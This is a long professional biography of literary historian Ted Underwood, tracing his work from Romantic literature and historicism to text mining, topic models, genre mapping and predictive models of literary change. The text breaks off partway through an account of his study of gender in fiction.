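# Ted Underwood: a professional biography

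## Education and early work on Romantic literature and science, 1989 to 2009

Ted Underwood (born 1968) is an American literary historian and a professor of information sciences and English at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. He uses statistics and machine learning to study how literature has changed since the eighteenth century. He came to AI through literary history, when he began training statistical models on digital libraries to study long-term changes that involve more books than anyone can read. In recent years he has also built and tested language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict words, hoping to use them to represent the past. He writes on his website that he trained as a Romanticist and that his research is now "as much about information science as literary criticism".

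Romanticism is the movement in British literature of roughly 1780 to 1830, the age of Wordsworth and Keats. Historicism is the view that readers can understand a text or an idea only through the period that produced it, and that periods differ deeply. Distant reading is the study of literature through patterns across hundreds or thousands of books rather than close reading of a few. Underwood prefers the term "distant reading" to "digital humanities", the usual label for computer-assisted work in the humanities. This preference surprised his interviewer in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*' *The Digital in the Humanities*. Before 2010, he mostly worked as other scholars of Romanticism did, by reading poems, novels and scientific treatises closely.

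### Training and first posts

Underwood took a B.A. in philosophy at Williams College in 1989. In the summers of 1987 and 1988 he worked as a research programmer at AI Atlanta, a job he lists but does not describe in his *curriculum vitae* (2017). He then moved to English and received his Ph.D. from Cornell University in January 1997. His dissertation won Cornell's Messenger-Chalmers Graduate Prize for historical research and took second place in the Guilford Essay Competition for excellence in English prose.

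He spent 1997–98 as a visiting assistant professor at the University of Rochester and the next five years as an assistant professor at Colby College. In 2003 he joined the English department at Illinois. He became an associate professor there in 2007 and directed undergraduate studies from then until 2010. Illinois students put him on their list of excellent teachers for nine semesters between 2003 and 2009. His post in Information Sciences began in 2016.

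### How "energy" became a virtue

Underwood published his first article, *Productivism and the Vogue for "Energy" in Late Eighteenth-Century Britain* (1995), while he was still a graduate student. It begins with a change in everyday vocabulary. British writers had praised work with words like "industrious" and "diligent", which describe deliberate effort, but late in the eighteenth century they increasingly used "energy".

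In 1790 the word "energy" did not yet have its modern meaning in physics, but Underwood argues that it already carried a theory of work. In this theory, people impose diligence on themselves, whereas energy rises in them as it does in the rest of nature. Work thus came to look natural and spontaneous, and Underwood found that this idea especially appealed to the British middle classes. They probably liked it because a man who works from his own energy seems to answer to nobody, while diligence is what masters look for in a servant.

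"Productivism", the other key word in the article's title, is historians' term for the belief that people, machines and natural forces all do fundamentally the same kind of work. Underwood dates the spread of this belief to the late eighteenth century. His boldest claim connects it to the first law of thermodynamics, which physicists formulated in the mid-nineteenth century. The law holds that energy is never created or destroyed and only changes form, as when a steam engine turns heat into motion. Victorian journalists and lecturers treated it as a truth about the whole world, including human effort. Underwood argues that this was because their readers had long thought of labor and natural force as the same thing. He concludes that the law would not have had the impact it did if Romanticism had not prepared readers for it.

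This claim concerns how the public received the law and leaves open how physicists found it. It is also counterfactual, so a shift in vocabulary alone cannot settle it. The timing of the shift fits Underwood's argument, but evidence that Victorian popularizers used the older language of work would strengthen it. He addressed that side of the problem in the last chapter of his first book and in a 2006 essay on how the conservation of energy became "the highest law in all science".

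The article may also be his first attempt at distant reading. In the University of Illinois Library's podcast *It Takes Ted Underwood*, he recalled that as a graduate student in the 1990s he tried to trace the evolution of ideas in the very small digital collections then available, and published an article. The 1995 article fits that description, and its keywords in the university's repository include "word frequencies" and "culturomics", a term for large-scale word counting that researchers coined about fifteen years after it was published.

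### *The Work of the Sun*

In *The Work of the Sun* (2005), Underwood extended the argument to the century from 1760 to 1860 and connected the poets' impersonal energy to a physical source, sunlight. Chemists of the period traced the work of muscles and minds back to the sun, and nineteenth-century journalists loved the conclusion that "all the labour done under the sun is really done by it".

John Ames of the University of Alberta traced the book's argument in a review, *Ted Underwood. The Work of the Sun* (2010). Underwood begins with Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier, who studied the gases involved in breathing, and with the doctors and chemists who built on their results, including Thomas Beddoes and Humphry Davy. They connected sunlight with the production of oxygen, and oxygen with the animation of living bodies. By the nineteenth century, the physiologist W. B. Carpenter could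 explain that plants store sunlight in chemical form and that it is released as heat in animal bodies and coal fires, so that stored sunlight powers both a ploughman and a steam engine.

The idea was also political, as reformers in the 1790s saw sunlight as an image of people and societies that improve under their own power. Erasmus Darwin's poem *The Loves of the Plants* (1789) and Richard Payne Knight's *Progress of Civil Society* (1796) reflect this view. Conservative satirists responded with *The Loves of the Triangles* (1798), which used the imagery of light against the reformers. The parody is good evidence for Underwood's argument, since satirists seldom use an association that their readers would not recognize.

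Underwood's chapter "Cowper's Spontaneous Task" applies these ideas to *The Task* (1785), William Cowper's long blank-verse poem, much of it about country life. The chapter's title is close to a contradiction, since a task is normally set by somebody else. Farming was an awkward subject for a poet who wanted to celebrate labor, because some people worked the land and others owned it. Cowper describes rural labor as "no toil". As Ames retells Underwood's reading, this presents the laborer as applying to the soil a force as boundless as sunshine, and wealth as coming out of the ground as constantly as the sun shines. Wealth then appears to be a gift of nature, taken from nobody, which softens the conflict between laborers and landowners. Underwood's Cowper thus treats farming in the way that the word "energy" treated the middle-class professions.

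Underwood reads Wordsworth's *The Excursion* (1814) as describing a force that runs through nature and belongs to no one. That raises the question of who may claim what the force produces, so the later chapters turn to economists and engineers. In his account, David Ricardo and Karl Marx hold that capital grows when industry and human labor appropriate nature. French and English engineers, meanwhile, had learned to measure work by multiplying force by the distance through which it acts, so that raising a hundred-pound weight ten feet takes 1,000 foot-pounds, whether a man, a horse or an engine lifts it. This turned what had been a compliment to a person's character into the kind of quantity that the first law of thermodynamics requires.

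Ames judged that Underwood "by and large" made his case, and called the premise "both novel and convincing". He liked the Cowper chapter least because he thought it was heavy on quotation and did less than the earlier chapters to tie the sun to social progress. The complaint has some force, because any poem about farming will mention the sun, and a reader needs reasons to think Cowper meant more than the weather. Ames also objected to the absence of people who worked on electricity, such as Volta, Galvani and Franklin. Their absence matters because electricity was the main rival to sunlight as an explanation of what animates living things. Bruce Clarke, in the *European Romantic Review*, praised the important manuscript sources and the range of little-known works in physics, engineering and economics that Underwood used. The book's publisher chose that sentence for its advertising, so it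 doesn't show whether Clarke had reservations.

### Ghosts and historical difference

At Colby, before the book on the sun came out, Underwood started another project, on what people in the nineteenth century gained from thinking about history. Its best-known product is *Romantic Historicism and the Afterlife* (2002), an article in *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association. Romantic poets often write as if they could hear the past in the wind or the sea. Felicia Hemans, in "The Voice of the Wind" (1828), hears triumphal processions and harps from vanished cities. Underwood argued that the pleasure of such passages is related to the pleasure of seeing a ghost.

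Underwood defined a historicist as someone who describes how standards like civility change their meaning, rather than measuring past ages against a common standard. His early example is Thomas Blackwell, a scholar who defended Homer in 1735 for calling the warrior Menelaus "loud-voiced". The epithet sounds coarse to a modern ear, but Blackwell argued that strong lungs were a large part of leadership "before the Invention of Trumpets or Drums".

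Blackwell's students taught James Macpherson, who in the 1760s published what he presented as translations from Ossian, an ancient Scottish bard. The poems were largely Macpherson's own invention and were popular across Europe for about seventy years. They are full of ghosts, many more than appear in the Gaelic ballads Macpherson knew. Underwood noticed two odd things about these ghosts. First, they stand for the strangeness of "other times", a phrase Macpherson repeats constantly, and the oldest are so remote that their words barely reach the living. Second, they are physical beings who live on earth, in the wind and mist, and can even feel pain.

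Underwood's explanation is that many readers had begun to doubt the Christian heaven, or at least to want an alternative to fall back on. Orthodox belief in bodily resurrection raised grotesque puzzles, such as whether a cannibal or his victim would get the eaten flesh on Judgment Day. An afterlife in nature avoided these puzzles, and philosophers soon proposed an afterlife in history as well. In a lecture published in 1792, J. G. Herder argued that the self is largely inherited. People think in a language their ancestors invented, live by maxims they did not devise, and pass all of this on to children, pupils and friends without noticing. On this view, the parts of a person's mind live on in other minds even after names and monuments have perished.

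Underwood tested his account of Ossian's popularity by looking at what later writers borrowed. They showed little interest in Macpherson's battles and rarely used his contorted plots, but Coleridge, Byron, Wordsworth and Anna Seward all borrowed his ghosts. The test is sensible, though ghosts are the easiest part of Ossian to imitate, so Underwood also had to argue that these writers wanted more from them than a generic scare. He differed from Terry Castle, who had read the hauntings of Gothic novels as a denial of the body and a retreat into private feeling, and from Adam Potkay, who had extended that reading to Macpherson. Underwood agreed with Castle that such writing denies the finality of death, but he pointed out that Macpherson's ghosts have bodies of a sort and usually come in crowds. They offered readers the prospect of company after death, as the church had once done.

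Underwood uses Keats, who knew no Greek and had never seen Greece, to bring social class into the argument. In his sonnet "On Seeing the Elgin Marbles" (1817), Keats describes the "dizzy pain" of looking at the sculptures across a gulf of time, but hardly describes the sculptures themselves. Underwood reads Keats as turning a social handicap into a claim to distinction, since feeling time itself required real culture, while the Grand Tour required only money. In the 1820s, Hemans and others made a small genre out of this feeling, which Underwood named the historicist catalog poem. In these poems, a poet looks at the moon or the sea and lists the civilizations that saw it before.

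He ended with his own profession, literary criticism, where Stephen Greenblatt, the leading figure of the "new historicism", had opened a book on Shakespeare with the words "I began with the desire to speak with the dead". Greenblatt asks readers to give up the idea that a single author holds the power of a text, and promises in return a share in the process that keeps the dead alive. Underwood thought the loss rather small and the reward suspiciously large, much as in the bargain Herder had offered. He wrote that a wish for immortality may have helped to make historicism popular, but that he had not shown that it makes historicism wrong.

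*Stories of Parallel Lives and the Status Anxieties of Contemporary Historicism* (2004) traces the same wish in plays, novels and films of the late 1980s and 1990s. Its main examples are A. S. Byatt's novel *Possession*, in which two modern scholars investigate a love affair between Victorian poets, and Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia*, which alternates between the early nineteenth century and the present in one country house. Underwood read such plots as a response to worries about cultural standing. If high culture no longer sets people apart, the gap between past and present, which educated people pride themselves on feeling, is in danger too. The uncanny likeness between the two sets of characters threatens to close that gap but also preserves it, because the likeness is eerie only to someone who senses how far apart the periods are.

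By the end of the decade, Underwood was working on a book about "the prestige of limited historical knowledge", according to *Ted Underwood*, a short profile on Romantic Circles, a website for scholars of the Romantic period. He pursued that subject in *Why Literary Periods Mattered* (2013).

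## Literary periods, the blog and the turn to text mining, 2010 to 2015

Underwood changed the subject of his second book while he was writing it. He told the British Association for Romantic Studies, in its *Five Questions* interview, that he had planned a book about the historicist afterlife, the theme of his 2002 article. After a month in the archives of the University of London, he became convinced that courses on literary periods worked in much the same way. His editor, Emily-Jane Cohen, encouraged him to turn the book into a history of the discipline. So did Adam Potkay, whose account of Macpherson's ghosts Underwood had disputed. Underwood dropped a chapter on the later nineteenth-century novel and wrote one on twentieth-century curricula.

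### *Why Literary Periods Mattered*

In *Why Literary Periods Mattered* (2013), Underwood asks why English departments still organize their courses by period. Scholars have changed their minds several times since the mid-nineteenth century about what literature is and why anyone should teach it, but the survey of Romantic or Victorian literature has outlasted every change.

His answer is prestige. Aristocrats could claim the past by inheritance, as an unbroken line leading to them, but middle-class intellectuals around 1800 could not, so they favored a history of sudden breaks, in which being cultivated meant being able to feel how different other ages had been. F. D. Maurice brought this ideal into the curriculum of King's College London in the 1840s by introducing courses on single periods.

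The contrast between periods also gave English departments something of their own to teach. Historians could trace continuities and social scientists could argue about causes, but only literature departments taught classicism and romanticism as distinct worlds. In the early twentieth century, defenders of the period course complained that comparative literature and the history of ideas were too intellectual and would undermine the cultivation of character. Underwood told BARS that this complaint was a high-minded way of saying "You're diluting our disciplinary brand", and that periods had lasted for "marketing reasons".

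As a result, in Underwood's view, critics became skilled at describing movements and turning points but had little means of describing a change that took a century and had no turning point. This gave him his reason to count words, since a graph can show a slow rise over a hundred years without anyone having to decide where one phase ends and the next begins. He thought critics needed computers to describe gradual change across thousands of volumes, not to interpret single works, which they already did well.

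Jay Jin, then a doctoral student at UCLA, reviewed *Why Literary Periods Mattered* for *MAKE* magazine and described it as two projects, with five chapters of institutional history and a sixth that defends quantitative methods. He found the last chapter "fairly general", with the practical experiments left to Underwood's blog, but he valued it for making critics think about scale. His division of the book points to a gap in the argument. A history of why departments liked contrast can explain why they overlooked gradual change, but only actual results can show that there was much to overlook. Underwood also has to infer a good deal about motives in the historical chapters, because professors rarely wrote down that they kept the period survey for prestige.

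Underwood did not want to abolish period courses, and he still saw uses for a concept like romanticism. In a 2024 book chapter, *Literary Change*, he wrote that narrative works well for picking out the authors and events that exemplify a transformation, but often works poorly for describing continuous trends.

### *The Stone and the Shell*

Underwood began his blog, *The Stone and the Shell*, in 2010. The title recalls a dream in Wordsworth's *Prelude*, in which a rider carries a stone that stands for geometry and a shell that stands for poetry. The website ooh.directory lists the blog's tagline as "Using large digital libraries to advance literary history". In 2017, Underwood counted 98 posts and 248,000 views. A companion blog on cleaning up scanned text had four posts and 1,600 views.

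In some posts, Underwood taught methods he had only recently learned. When a reader asked him to recommend a statistics textbook, he replied that he had borrowed two from the library and couldn't recommend either. In other posts he presented unfinished research, and readers' objections could change the result. His first large study of word use developed this way.

### Old words and new words

In February 2012 Underwood posted *The differentiation of literary and nonliterary diction, 1700-1900*, which compared poetry, drama, fiction and nonfiction in 3,724 volumes. Judging by the 10,000 most frequent words, the first three all seemed to grow steadily less like nonfiction. In response, Katherine Harris persuaded him to add more women writers, as he reported a week later in *Literary and nonliterary diction, the sequel* (2012), and the historian Ben Schmidt showed that the overall effect was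 hard to replicate. One difficulty was that nonfiction was also becoming more varied, probably because it covered more and more specialized subjects, so a widening gap between fiction and nonfiction was hard to interpret.

By the time Underwood and Sellers published the finished study, *The Emergence of Literary Diction* (2012), they had given up the general claim and kept a narrower one about the age of words. Jordan Sellers, a doctoral student at Illinois, had selected the nineteenth-century books. Most of the eighteenth-century texts came from an existing set of transcriptions made by hand, and the Brown Women Writers Project provided others. The collection now held 4,275 documents, most of them whole books.

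For each year, they counted the words that had entered English before 1150 and divided the total by the number that had entered between 1150 and 1699. They left out words like "the" and "of", for which a writer has no real alternative. The division at 1150 is also a social one, because for about two centuries after the Norman Conquest, people spoke English but wrote almost entirely in other languages, and the learned part of the Old English vocabulary died out. When people began writing in English again, they borrowed learned words from French and Latin. The older words, such as "come", "finger" and "red", have therefore tended to sound plainer than later ones like "integrity" and "sensibility".

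In 1700 the genres hardly differed on this measure. Through most of the eighteenth century they all moved toward the newer, more learned words. Around 1800, poetry, fiction and drama began shifting back toward the older ones. By 1900, novels used the older words at almost twice the rate of nonfiction, and poems at nearly three times the rate. Drama changed in the same direction but less sharply, probably because dialogue stays close to speech and had never moved as far from the older words. Errors in the scanned nineteenth-century books are unlikely to explain the split between genres, since they would have to affect novels and nonfiction from the same decades differently.

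Underwood and Sellers then looked for the 200 words in poetry whose yearly frequency most closely followed the rise in older words after 1760. Most concerned feelings, the home, the body, and things people see and touch, especially the sea and the sunrise. About half of the 200 words that moved in the opposite direction described social relationships, and many suggested competition or display, such as "ambition", "pomp" and "taste". They concluded that poets had developed a specialized language out of words that seemed common to everyone, and that this language let poets claim a high cultural position for poetry while making it seem unrelated to rank. Underwood had made a similar argument about "energy" in 1995.

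Ryan Heuser and Long Le-Khac of the Stanford Literary Lab had found a closely related change, a move in nineteenth-century novels from abstract values toward concrete words. They connected it instead with the loss of small communities that shared a single set of values. Underwood and Sellers replied that plain words had become scarce only recently, so their return looks less like part of a steady move toward modernity. The longer timeline is evidence against a simple story of modernization, but it doesn't prove that writers were pursuing refinement. Underwood and Sellers thought both changes could be happening at once, and the age of the words might be a by-product of a change in subject matter. They called their essay a provocation rather than conclusive proof.

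### How a topic model works

The researchers began the diction study with a distinction they had chosen. A topic model, by contrast, is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, without researchers specifying the groups in advance. In *Topic modeling made just simple enough* (2012), Underwood explained the most common version to scholars who had been trusting the method without understanding how it worked.

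The method treats every document as a mixture of topics and every topic as a list of words with different probabilities. Suppose a computer has already assigned every word in a collection to a topic, except for one "lead" in one document. The word could belong to a topic about leadership, with "committee" and "organize", or to one about metals, with "mercury" and "arsenic". To calculate how likely each topic is, the computer multiplies how common "lead" is in that topic by how common the topic is in the rest of the document.

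In an invented example, "lead" makes up 2 percent of the leadership topic and 1 percent of the metals topic. Of the other 100 words in the document, 20 belong to leadership and 80 to metals. The score is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 for leadership and 0.01 × 80 = 0.8 for metals. Metals is twice as likely, even though "lead" is more typical of leadership, because the document is mostly about metals. The full formula adds small constants, which Underwood called "fudge factors", so that a topic in which the word has not yet appeared can still be chosen.

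In practice the computer starts by assigning every word to a topic at random. It then goes through the collection repeatedly, reassigning each word according to these odds. This concentrates words in topics where they are already common, and topics in documents where they are already common. The process settles down when the assignments are about as consistent as the documents allow.

Historians mostly liked topics they could name, such as trade, but Underwood preferred puzzling ones, because he learned little from a topic made up of "sea", "ship" and "boat". One topic that interested him included "deep", "bright", "wild" and "eye" alongside "where" and "when", and was most prominent in poetry from 1815 to 1835, especially in the work of Felicia Hemans and other women poets. Its words shared no subject, so he took it to be a style. He was less sure that topic models could serve as evidence,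 because the researcher chooses the number of topics and which words to leave out, and these choices strongly affect the result.

### A hundred years of literary criticism

Later that year, Underwood and Andrew Goldstone of Rutgers University used the method to study their own profession. In *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us* (2012), they modeled the articles in *PMLA*, the journal that had published Underwood's essay on ghosts. They worked independently, with different software. Goldstone modeled 5,940 articles with 100 topics, and Underwood modeled an overlapping run of the journal with 150.

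One of Underwood's topics, centered on "structure", "pattern" and "unity", began to rise in the 1940s. It at first looked like a trace of structuralism, the movement that studied myths and stories as systems of signs, but structuralism is supposed to have spread among literary critics at least a decade later. The articles where the topic was strongest dealt with symmetry or Renaissance number symbolism and did not discuss the movement's leading thinkers. Critics seem to have acquired the vocabulary before the theory, a kind of gradual change that a history of rival schools would miss.

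Goldstone's model had no matching topic. To check whether Underwood's topic was an accident of his settings, the two men took the item in which it was strongest, a 1972 letter about the structure of *Wuthering Heights*, and looked it up in Goldstone's model. About half of the letter's words fell into three topics, and the largest, at 24 percent, combined "structure" and "form" with "experience" and "reality". Goldstone and Underwood compared the two models to jigsaw puzzles of the same picture cut into different numbers of pieces. Both models also showed critics steadily losing interest in words like "evidence" and "fact".

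The agreement makes it unlikely that these trends come from one person's settings, but both models share the method's weaknesses. Schmidt warned in *Words Alone* that a label based on a topic's top few words can mislead, and that a graph of a topic over time can hide large changes in the words documents use. A curve for "structure" could therefore combine different habits of word use from the 1940s and the 1970s. Goldstone and Underwood acknowledged a related limit, that critics might use the same word for different reasons and the model would not show it.

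They expanded the study to seven journals in *The Quiet Transformations of Literary Studies* (2014). The data, which they released as *Metadata and Modeling Outputs* (2014), cover 21,367 articles and 13,221 distinct author names. Their main conclusion was that concepts critics regard as fundamental to their field are more recent, and have varied more, than critics commonly assume.

### Finding the novels in HathiTrust

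HathiTrust, a shared digital library of scanned books from research libraries, held more than 13 million volumes by 2015, but its catalog often failed to record whether a book was a novel, a play or a sermon. Underwood reported in *Understanding Genre in a Collection of a Million Volumes* (2015) that a scholar who relied on the catalog would find only about a third of the fiction, poetry and drama. Some had searched this way and concluded that HathiTrust didn't have the books.

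Correct labels for whole books would not have been enough, because most books mix genres. A volume of poems may open with a prose introduction, and a Victorian novel may end with ten pages of advertisements. In Google's collection of English fiction, the word "cloth" is most frequent in the late nineteenth century, apparently because publishers advertised clothbound books in the back pages.

In *Mapping Mutable Genres in Structurally Complex Volumes* (2013), Underwood, Black and colleagues began with 469,200 volumes from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They used predictive models, which learn from labeled examples to estimate the label of a new text. These models depend mostly on word counts. Past-tense verbs of speech, for instance, are a good sign of fiction. The team extracted 32,209 volumes of fiction and used them to explore how often novelists wrote in the first person, a question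 critics had hardly studied.

They trained another model on 288 novels, using only 40 words, and it identified the point of view correctly about 97 percent of the time. First-person narration fell from roughly half of fiction in the eighteenth century to about a quarter in the nineteenth. The evidence for the early period was weak, because only 568 of the volumes dated from before 1800 and these included more than ten reprints of some popular books. The team therefore repeated the test on 774 works that scholars had chosen by hand, without reprints, and found much the same decline, which makes the result fairly convincing. They speculated that writers like Jane Austen had contributed to the decline by making third-person narration more flexible.

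Without looking for it, the team also found that first-person novels contained unusually many numbers, along with words like "ship" and "island". Many of the most strongly first-person books were imitations of *Robinson Crusoe*, whose hero often counts his goats. But the pattern held across the whole collection, and the team suspected that it extended to other adventure stories about acquiring land and goods.

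Mapping the genre of every page took longer. Michael Black designed the first version of a program for labeling pages, then developed it further with Boris Capitanu, a research programmer. Shawn Ballard, a graduate student, supervised the labeling. Five readers labeled most of the pages in 223 books at least twice, and Underwood labeled another 191 books himself. The final models used 1,036 words and word categories, plus 26 other clues, such as a page's position in its book. A second step corrected isolated mistakes, since a page labeled nonfiction in the middle of a novel is probably fiction.

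Underwood released the map in 2014. It covered 854,476 English-language volumes published from 1700 to 1922, more than 276 million pages. In one volume of Wordsworth's poetry, the models separated the poems from his tragedy *The Borderers* and found the short preface between them. The readers had agreed with one another on 94.5 percent of pages, and the models matched their consensus on 93.6 percent. That comparison may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because an earlier program had helped to choose about half of the sample books. When Underwood added books picked at random, accuracy fell by almost one percentage point.

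For scholars who wanted cleaner collections, he left out the least certain volumes and removed obvious intruders, such as encyclopedias, by hand. The resulting collections held 102,349 volumes of fiction, 61,286 of poetry and 18,111 of drama, and fewer than 3 percent of their pages belonged to another genre. As a result of this filtering, the poetry collection missed an estimated 30 percent of the poetry.

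Underwood had expected to need separate models for each century, since a historicist assumes that "fiction" meant different things in 1750 and 1850. The separate models did worse than one model for the whole period. He could not tell whether broad genres had changed less than he had thought, whether the library's many reprints had blurred the difference between the centuries, or whether half the examples were too few for a model to learn from. Narrower genres gave a different result. The team could not train a single model to recognize both *Frankenstein* and *Dracula* as gothic, and Underwood returned to that problem in his later work on genre.

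Raising accuracy from 89.4 percent to its final level took about six months, and Underwood published a list of what had not worked, including elaborate combinations of algorithms that had taken up a month. In *Distant reading and the blurry edges of genre* (2014), he admitted that most of his colleagues had been right to build small collections by hand, and that mining a whole library was not the ideal place to start. The labels he produced were still useful to other scholars. Copyright law kept HathiTrust from releasing many of its books, but its research center could publish word counts for each page, and scholars could use the labels to pick out the novels.

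### Money, machines and colleagues

This research needed more computing power and time than an English department usually provides. In 2012, a topic model of about 2,000 volumes took Underwood's desktop computer a day. He got past that limit with grants. The Andrew W. Mellon Foundation supported his early text mining from 2010 to 2012 with $70,000, his share of a larger project led by John Unsworth and Matthew Jockers. It then gave $40,000 for a project on scale in literary study. He also received 30,000 hours on a supercomputer in Pittsburgh and a $25,000 fellowship at Illinois's own supercomputing center.

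He had a $57,100 start-up grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities and an $85,000 Digital Innovation Fellowship from the American Council of Learned Societies for the genre map. The fellowship, which he called "absolutely vital", paid for his time. His college named him an LAS Centennial Scholar for 2013 to 2016, an award that came with $30,000, and he became a full professor of English in 2014. That year he joined Text Mining the Novel, a six-year project led by Andrew Piper at McGill University.

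His collaborators increasingly came from outside literary studies. Loretta Auvil and Capitanu, at Illinois's informatics institute, built the search tools for the diction study. Underwood served on the dissertation committee of David Bamman, a computer scientist who advised him on machine learning for the genre map. He wrote "A Bayesian Mixed Effects Model of Literary Character" (2014), a paper on modeling characters in novels, with Bamman and Noah Smith, an expert in the computational analysis of language. Underwood had spoken at Romanticists' conferences in 2010 and 2011, but they presented this paper to the Association for Computational Linguistics. He told BARS that research on this scale "may also just take more than one pair of hands", and that he hoped to build something like the Stanford Literary Lab at Illinois.

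## Information Sciences and Distant Horizons, 2016 to 2022

On August 16, 2016, Underwood joined the School of Information Sciences, or iSchool, at Illinois while keeping his professorship in English. He had been collaborating more and more with its students and faculty, and said he had come to see it as "a second intellectual home". In the university's announcement, *Underwood joins iSchool faculty*, Dean Allen Renear called digital humanities a rapidly growing area in libraries and information services, and said the appointment would let more students work with "a major figure doing pathbreaking research". Underwood also had a practical reason for the move. He told a seminar in Pittsburgh, described in Wipf's (2019) *Challenges of metadata and future of digital humanities curriculum on the table*, that joining the iSchool let him work with graduate students in computer science, whereas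 English students who wanted to learn programming had to fit it around a demanding curriculum.

He spent 2015–16 as an associate of the university's Center for Advanced Study, with a project called *The Social Differentiation of Literary Genres 1800-1950*. In 2016 he joined the editorial board of *Cultural Analytics*, a journal named after the field that studies culture with statistics and computation. The Text Mining the Novel project provided 120,000 Canadian dollars for his share of its research. In 2019 he was Scaliger visiting professor at Leiden University in the Netherlands.

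When Underwood joined the iSchool, his third book was called *The Horizon of Literary History*. By August 2017, he had an advance contract with the University of Chicago Press and had retitled the book *The Curved Horizon of Literary History*. The press published it in 2019 as *Distant Horizons*. All three titles draw on the idea that a reader can miss the longest trends in literature, much as a traveler can drive across a continent and never notice that the earth is round.

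### Learning a label from examples

In the preface to *Distant Horizons* (2019), Underwood explains why earlier attempts to count words had disappointed critics. In the 1970s a scholar could prove that Jonathan Swift used many connective words, but could not easily explain what this meant for a reader of Swift. Underwood starts instead from a judgment people made in the past, such as a librarian's decision to class a novel as detective fiction. He then trains a predictive model to reproduce that judgment from the words in the books.

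His models mostly use logistic regression, a method that turns word frequencies into a probability. In an invented example, a model of detective fiction uses only two words, "police" and "love", and counts how often each occurs per 10,000 words of a novel:

score = −1 + (0.5 × police) − (0.2 × love)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

A novel with 8 uses of "police" and 5 of "love" scores −1 + 4 − 1 = 2, which the second formula converts into a probability of about 88 percent. A novel with 1 use of "police" and 10 of "love" scores −2.5, which gives a probability of about 8 percent. A score of zero means even odds. During training, the computer adjusts the weights, here 0.5 and −0.2, until the novels that readers called detective fiction get high probabilities and the others get low ones. Underwood's real models use thousands of words, and he tests them on books that were not used in training.

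The method becomes useful for history when he applies a model to books that other readers labeled. Suppose the invented model learned from books that reviewers of the 1930s called detective novels, and a Victorian mystery contains 3 uses of "police" and 5 of "love". The book's score is −0.5, or 38 percent, so the model narrowly rejects it. One such mistake means little, but if the model rejected most Victorian mysteries, readers in the two periods probably had different kinds of book in mind.

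Underwood calls this "perspectival modeling". It relies on the tendency of machine learning models to absorb the prejudices in their examples, which causes trouble elsewhere. A bank that trains a model on past loan decisions will probably reproduce the biases of its loan officers. A historian may want a model to reproduce the biases of past readers so that he can study them.

Underwood first used the method on a large scale in *The Life Cycles of Genres* (2016). Some scholars treat "crime fiction" as one tradition from the Newgate novels of the 1830s, which were about famous criminals, to Agatha Christie. Others think that genres change constantly, or that a new set replaces the old one about once a generation. Underwood gathered groups of books that particular readers or institutions had classed together, and tested how well a model trained on one group could identify books in the others.

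The results differed by genre. The boundary of detective fiction stayed "remarkably stable", as Underwood and Bamman (2016) put it in *The instability of gender*. A model trained on nineteenth-century "scientific romance" easily recognized modern science fiction, although nobody used the later name at the time. A single model did not reliably recognize the books that readers have called Gothic, which fits the trouble Underwood's team had already had with *Frankenstein* and *Dracula*. Models of genre are often more than 90 percent accurate, so the successes are good evidence against the idea that genres are replaced every generation. The failure with the Gothic is harder to interpret, because the tradition may be several traditions, or it may depend on plots and moods that word counts don't capture.

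### What got a poet reviewed

Underwood wrote *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige* (2016) with Jordan Sellers, his partner in the diction study. Literary historians widely believe that elite and popular taste diverged around the end of the nineteenth century, a split that the critic Andreas Huyssen called the "great divide". Underwood and Sellers reasoned that, as the two styles diverged, it should get easier to guess from a book's words whether a selective magazine had reviewed it. They thought a model might be only 60 percent accurate for 1840–59 and hoped for 80 percent by the twentieth century.

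They collected 360 volumes of poetry from 1820 to 1919 that had been reviewed in 14 periodicals, among them the *Edinburgh Review* and the *Atlantic*. They picked another 360 at random from HathiTrust, leaving out authors already in the first group. A hostile review counted as much as a friendly one, since the editor had at least thought the book worth attention. The model used the 3,200 most common words. They trained 636 versions, each without one author's books, and tested each version on the books left out, so that the model could not simply recognize an author's habits.

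Underwood and Sellers's model correctly classified 77.5 percent of the volumes, and 79.2 percent when they allowed for date of publication. Scholars and graduate students who guessed from single pages were right 64 percent of the time, though the model had the advantage of whole books. Underwood and Sellers were surprised that one list of words worked for the whole century. It separated Byron's *The Prophecy of Dante* from obscure poetry of 1821 and T. S. Eliot's *Prufrock* from obscure poetry of 1917. Models trained on only a quarter of the century still correctly classified an average of 76.8 percent of all the volumes.

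The words that raised a volume's chances were mostly concrete and rather bleak, such as "hollow", "blind" and "shuddering". "Kindness", "valour" and "homes" lowered them, as did the first-person plural. Many of the obscure volumes contained uplifting religious or patriotic verse, like George Loomis's poem for Decoration Day (1891), which honors "those who battled for these homes of ours". A poem like Christina Rossetti's "Echo", with its "pulse for pulse, breath for breath", did much better.

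The great divide hardly appeared. Accuracy was 77.3 percent for volumes published before 1876 and 80.5 percent for later ones. It dropped clearly only for the years before 1840, to 66.7 percent. The elite style in poetry was therefore already distinct by the mid-nineteenth century.

Underwood and Sellers also found that poetry as a whole moved toward the language of the reviewed volumes. A model trained on poems from 1845–69 assigned poems of the 1870s a higher probability of having been reviewed than the poems in its training set. They suggested that poets may have imitated and slightly exaggerated earlier successes, or that readers may have formed their taste by contrasting the latest books with an embarrassing past. On either explanation, the modernists' insistence on the concrete image looks more like the continuation of a Victorian trend than a revolt against the Victorians.

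HathiTrust draws mainly on American libraries, which kept more obscure American poets than obscure British ones. The model correctly classified 83.5 percent of the American and Canadian volumes but only 74.7 percent of the British and Irish ones, so part of its success probably comes from what libraries happened to keep. It also had no information about rhyme or meter, so it cannot show whether free verse was a revolution. Underwood and Sellers concluded only that the threshold for being noticed was stable, and did not claim that poetry as a whole stayed the same.

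### Women and men in fiction

Underwood wrote *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (2018) with David Bamman, by then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sabrina Lee, a graduate student at Illinois. They used BookNLP, a program that finds the characters in a novel, matches different names for the same person, such as "Elizabeth" and "Elizabeth Bennet", and collects the verbs, adjectives and possessions linked to each character. BookNLP infers gender from names and titles such as "Lady", so the study had to leave out first-person narrators.

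They applied it to 104,000 works of fiction, most of them published between 1780 and 2007. They first found that women wrote about half of the titles around 1850 but only about a quarter around 1950. Underwood and his colleagues suspected that libraries might have been slower to buy books by women, so they sampled four years of *Publishers Weekly*, the American book trade's magazine, by hand. Only 56 percent of the fiction in the sample was in HathiTrust, but the decline in women's share was, if anything, steeper in the sample.

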